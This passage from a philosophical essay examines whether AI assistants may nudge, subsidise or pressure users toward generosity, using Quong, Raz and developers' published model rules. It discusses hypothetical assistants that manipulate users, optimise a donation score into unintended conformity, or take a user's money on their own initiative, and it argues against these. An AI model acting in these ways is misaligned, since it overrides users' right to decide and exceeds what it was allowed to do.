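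The political philosopher Jonathan Quong objects that even a subsidy like this is manipulative. He uses Robert Nozick's account, in which one person manipulates another by deliberately changing his options, doing so to get him to choose something he otherwise wouldn't have chosen, and leaving him with options he likes less than the original ones. Before the charge, Daniel has an extra £24 a year to spend on whatever he likes. Afterwards he doesn't have the money, but concerts are free. He would rather have the money, since he could always have spent it on a concert. If the free ticket gets him to go, the company has subjected his choice to its own opinion of what is worthwhile. Quong concludes that Raz can't reject coercion for violating autonomy and still accept subsidies.

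Billingham answers on Raz's behalf that the objection assumes people were entitled to keep the money. Raz thinks citizens have a duty to provide each other with the conditions for autonomy, including good options. If a tax collects only what they already owe, the situation before the tax was unjust, so Quong can't use it as the standard of comparison.

This reply works only if good options would be missing without the government's help. Quong asks why they would be missing if everyone had a fair share of resources, since people who valued concerts could buy tickets. He thinks nearly every answer relies on a low opinion of people's ability to pursue their own good, and he defines paternalism as trying to improve someone's life because of such an opinion. He makes an exception for public goods, which markets undersupply even when everyone chooses sensibly, but he thinks few subsidised activities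 qualify.

Matthew Kramer replies that a subsidy, like a shopkeeper's price, reflects how people are disposed to behave and doesn't imply that they are incapable of choosing well. Billingham thinks Kramer misunderstands Quong, who counts such judgements about dispositions as paternalistic too. In one of Quong's examples, a woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes a conference paper, because she expects him to watch football otherwise. If that is paternalistic, so are many affectionate acts. But Quong claims only that there is a presumption against such treatment, and a couple can overcome it more easily than a company that has never met Daniel.

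Whoever is right, the dispute is about what counts as manipulation, not what makes an action virtuous. The offer of £250 left Daniel better off, so on Nozick's account nobody manipulated him, but the payment still couldn't make his gift generous. The concert subsidy may manipulate him in Quong's sense, yet he may still end up loving Schubert for the music.

### When the agent is a company

These philosophers were writing about governments. Daniel has to pay his taxes, but he can cancel his subscription to the assistant. If he knew about the £2 and agreed to it, Quong's objection is much weaker, though how much weaker depends on how easily he could leave. Leaving may be hard after five years, because the assistant holds his messages, calendar and accounts, and his employer may expect him to use it.

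A company also lacks some of the justifications a government has. Raz relies on citizens' duties to each other, and Wall relies on the responsibility that people in a democracy share. Daniel and Colin only use the same product, and they didn't elect the people who wrote its rules. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the rules Anthropic has published for its Claude models make the company's decision-making processes the final authority. The rules also rank Anthropic above the businesses that deploy Claude, and those businesses above users.

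Companies can give users some say. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company publishes the rules for its models partly so that people can identify and question how AI treats them. Laukkonen and colleagues report that OpenAI also surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed some rules that disagreed with public opinion, though it rejected other proposals. Most products involve less consultation than this, but the company still decides which proposals to accept.

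A company has less reason than a government to be neutral about the good life. Many political philosophers think a government shouldn't take sides between reasonable views of it, because it governs people who hold all of them. A monastery may take sides, and so may an app that monks choose to install. Laukkonen and colleagues want a market in which organisations supply the values and users choose among them. They imagine a parent buying a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. This would protect the parent's freedom to choose, but the child would have to live with values the parent chose.

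An assistant can also treat its users individually. Mang accepts Quong's point that a government usually can't make fine distinctions between citizens. He therefore has to allow for exceptions, such as hermits who may not need human relationships, and claims only that these relationships are good for "most, if not all, people". An assistant could block betting for Colin and let Daniel keep his £5 on the Grand National, so prudent people would no longer be restricted in order to protect others. But the company would have to decide that Colin in particular couldn't manage his own life, which is more insulting than a law that applies to everyone. It would also need his betting records to decide this.

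### Measuring motives by behaviour

A system that can't see why Daniel gives has to measure something else. Suppose its designer bases a score on his donations, then adds the offers of help in his messages and his answers to a monthly question about why he gave. The system tries different methods and keeps the ones that raise the score. Presets bring in more donations, reminders produce more offers of help, and a hint that good answers mention other people's needs improves his answers. The system now aims at conformity because that is what the score measures, though nobody intended this.

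The behavioural tests for character would narrow the gap, but they require much more personal data.

| What the designer wants to know | What she would have to collect | What it costs in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Does Daniel's giving last? | Years of payments and messages | The company keeps a long record of his life |
| Is he generous in other settings? | Accounts from colleagues, friends and family | Other people's troubles enter his file |
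| Does he resent giving? | Amounts he typed and deleted, perhaps his pulse | He can't keep a passing reluctance to himself |
| Does he give when nobody is watching? | Secret observation | He is never really alone |

The last test is hard to run fairly. If Daniel agrees beforehand, he knows somebody may be watching, which weakens the test. If he doesn't agree, the company is spying on him. And Ruth, who could best say whether he was kind when he brought the money round, never signed up for the assistant.

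Laukkonen and colleagues face a similar problem in measuring human flourishing. Existing benchmarks mostly grade single answers. The researchers want studies that follow users over time and track mood, loneliness, independence, skills and resilience. Because such data are difficult to collect, they also suggest short-term signs, such as whether users feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others, act less on impulse, and learn to do alone what the system helped them do.

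The most useful test for Daniel is whether he does it alone. If he notices unprompted that a colleague is struggling, he has learned something. But none of these signs would distinguish a generous man from a confident fraudster, who is also independent, skilled and good at noticing when people are struggling.

Laukkonen and colleagues also propose that an assistant could use its memory to track a user's goals, values and growth, so that it could put long-term projects ahead of impulsive requests. That might help Daniel, but a record of what he cares about and when he gives in to impulse would be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate him.

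A designer could learn a good deal with less intrusion. She could ask a few hundred volunteers to share their data for a year, interview their friends with everyone's permission, and withdraw the assistant's help from half of the volunteers. This would show which methods tended to leave people more generous, and she could then offer those methods to all users without inspecting their motives. She still wouldn't know whether Daniel was generous, but she would need to know that only if she planned to decide, person by person, whom to pressure and when to stop.

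### What conformity is worth

When Ruth needs £200 for rent, Daniel's conformity is worth nearly as much to her as generosity, because her landlord will accept the money even if Daniel resents giving it. Conformity is worth much less when she is in hospital and wants company. A visitor who keeps checking the clock because the assistant is paying him by the hour may be worse than no visitor.

Other people may also have a right to Daniel's conformity. Suppose Ruth lent him £200 last year and he never paid it back. As with the car buyer, a court could enforce her claim without considering his character. Arneson suspects that harms and benefits to people, and their fair distribution, explain everything we morally owe to each other. On that view, the reason to make Daniel pay is what the money does for Ruth, and his character doesn't affect that reason.

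Unlike the pursuit of virtue, justice also limits how much anyone may demand. Once Daniel has repaid the £200 and any interest, Ruth's claim is satisfied, even if he is furious. A system designed to improve his character would treat his fury as a reason to continue.

But if Ruth never lent him anything, she usually has no right to his money. A society that thought people in her position should have a right to help could tax everyone who earned as much as Daniel to pay her a housing benefit. Since the tax would be for Ruth's good, not Daniel's, it wouldn't be paternalistic by Quong's definition.

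Even if Daniel owes Ruth £200, the debt doesn't give the assistant the authority to take the money from him. Transferring it on its own initiative would be similar to a creditor breaking into a debtor's house to collect. The assistant could remind him of the debt and refuse to write a letter denying that Ruth had ever lent him anything. Refusing wouldn't force him to do anything, and he could still write the letter himself.

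### What developers' rules say about paternalism

AI developers' rules already limit how far their systems may go in improving users. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to fix it as asked. Claude should also consider users' long-term flourishing, but "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Anthropic describes flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and various forms of paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

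OpenAI takes a similar approach. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of its rules, says that models should help users "make their own best decisions". They should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda, but should still try to understand users' goals and criticise their ideas when appropriate. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, an update in December 2025 added instructions to "love humanity, be curious, be warm". These instructions concern the model's character, and a warm assistant could still meddle in users' decisions.

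Laukkonen and colleagues go further than either company in making flourishing the goal, and they insist that users and communities must define it. They leave open when a system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of his longer-term flourishing, and who would be accountable if the system was wrong.

These limits rest mostly on respect for persons. If they rested on the nature of virtue, they would disappear whenever an imposition could produce good character. Daniel's implant made him generous, but it still violated his right to make decisions about his own life. The two grounds also have different implications for help that he asks for. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. If Daniel is content on reflection to have the assistant choose all his gifts, that standard seems to permit it,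 although a generous person would want to see for himself who needed help.

Anthropic treats reliance differently when a person has said that he wants to improve his own abilities, and it counts supporting someone's growth as a sign of real care. This comes closer to a concern for virtue, but the user's own wishes still largely decide when it applies. Laukkonen and colleagues give a different reason for restraint. They argue that a good life depends on local knowledge and personal trade-offs, so any central attempt to define it will end in paternalism or authoritarianism. Their argument rests on ignorance and disagreement about what a good life is, so it would apply to a central definition of pleasure as well as virtue.

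Anthropic hopes Claude will be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". It prefers cultivating Claude's judgement to giving it strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does give, partly because it has found that unexplained constraints tend to generalise less well. This resembles Aristotle's view of how to educate someone, but Anthropic doesn't ask Claude to educate its users this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of respect for persons in the debate about governments. In the first, respecting people means respecting their ability to examine and revise their views, and giving them valid reasons when promoting something good. The second also requires respecting the views they already hold, provided that they hold them reasonably and that the views are part of who they are.

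An assistant that followed the first version could openly tell Daniel why it thought his brother was wrong about people looking after themselves. This would also satisfy the argument about virtue, because it would rely on Daniel understanding the reasons. The second version would require more caution if that belief were central to how Daniel saw himself. But an assistant that never questioned his beliefs would be treating him as though he couldn't change his mind.

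Suppose a stingy man has heard an AI assistant's reasons for being generous, thought about them, and asked it not to raise the subject again. The assistant should respect his right to make decisions about his own life and leave the subject alone until he brings it up, even if he never does and stays stingy for the rest of his life. The argument that virtue cannot be imposed does not give the assistant a reason to stop, because he might still be persuaded next year.
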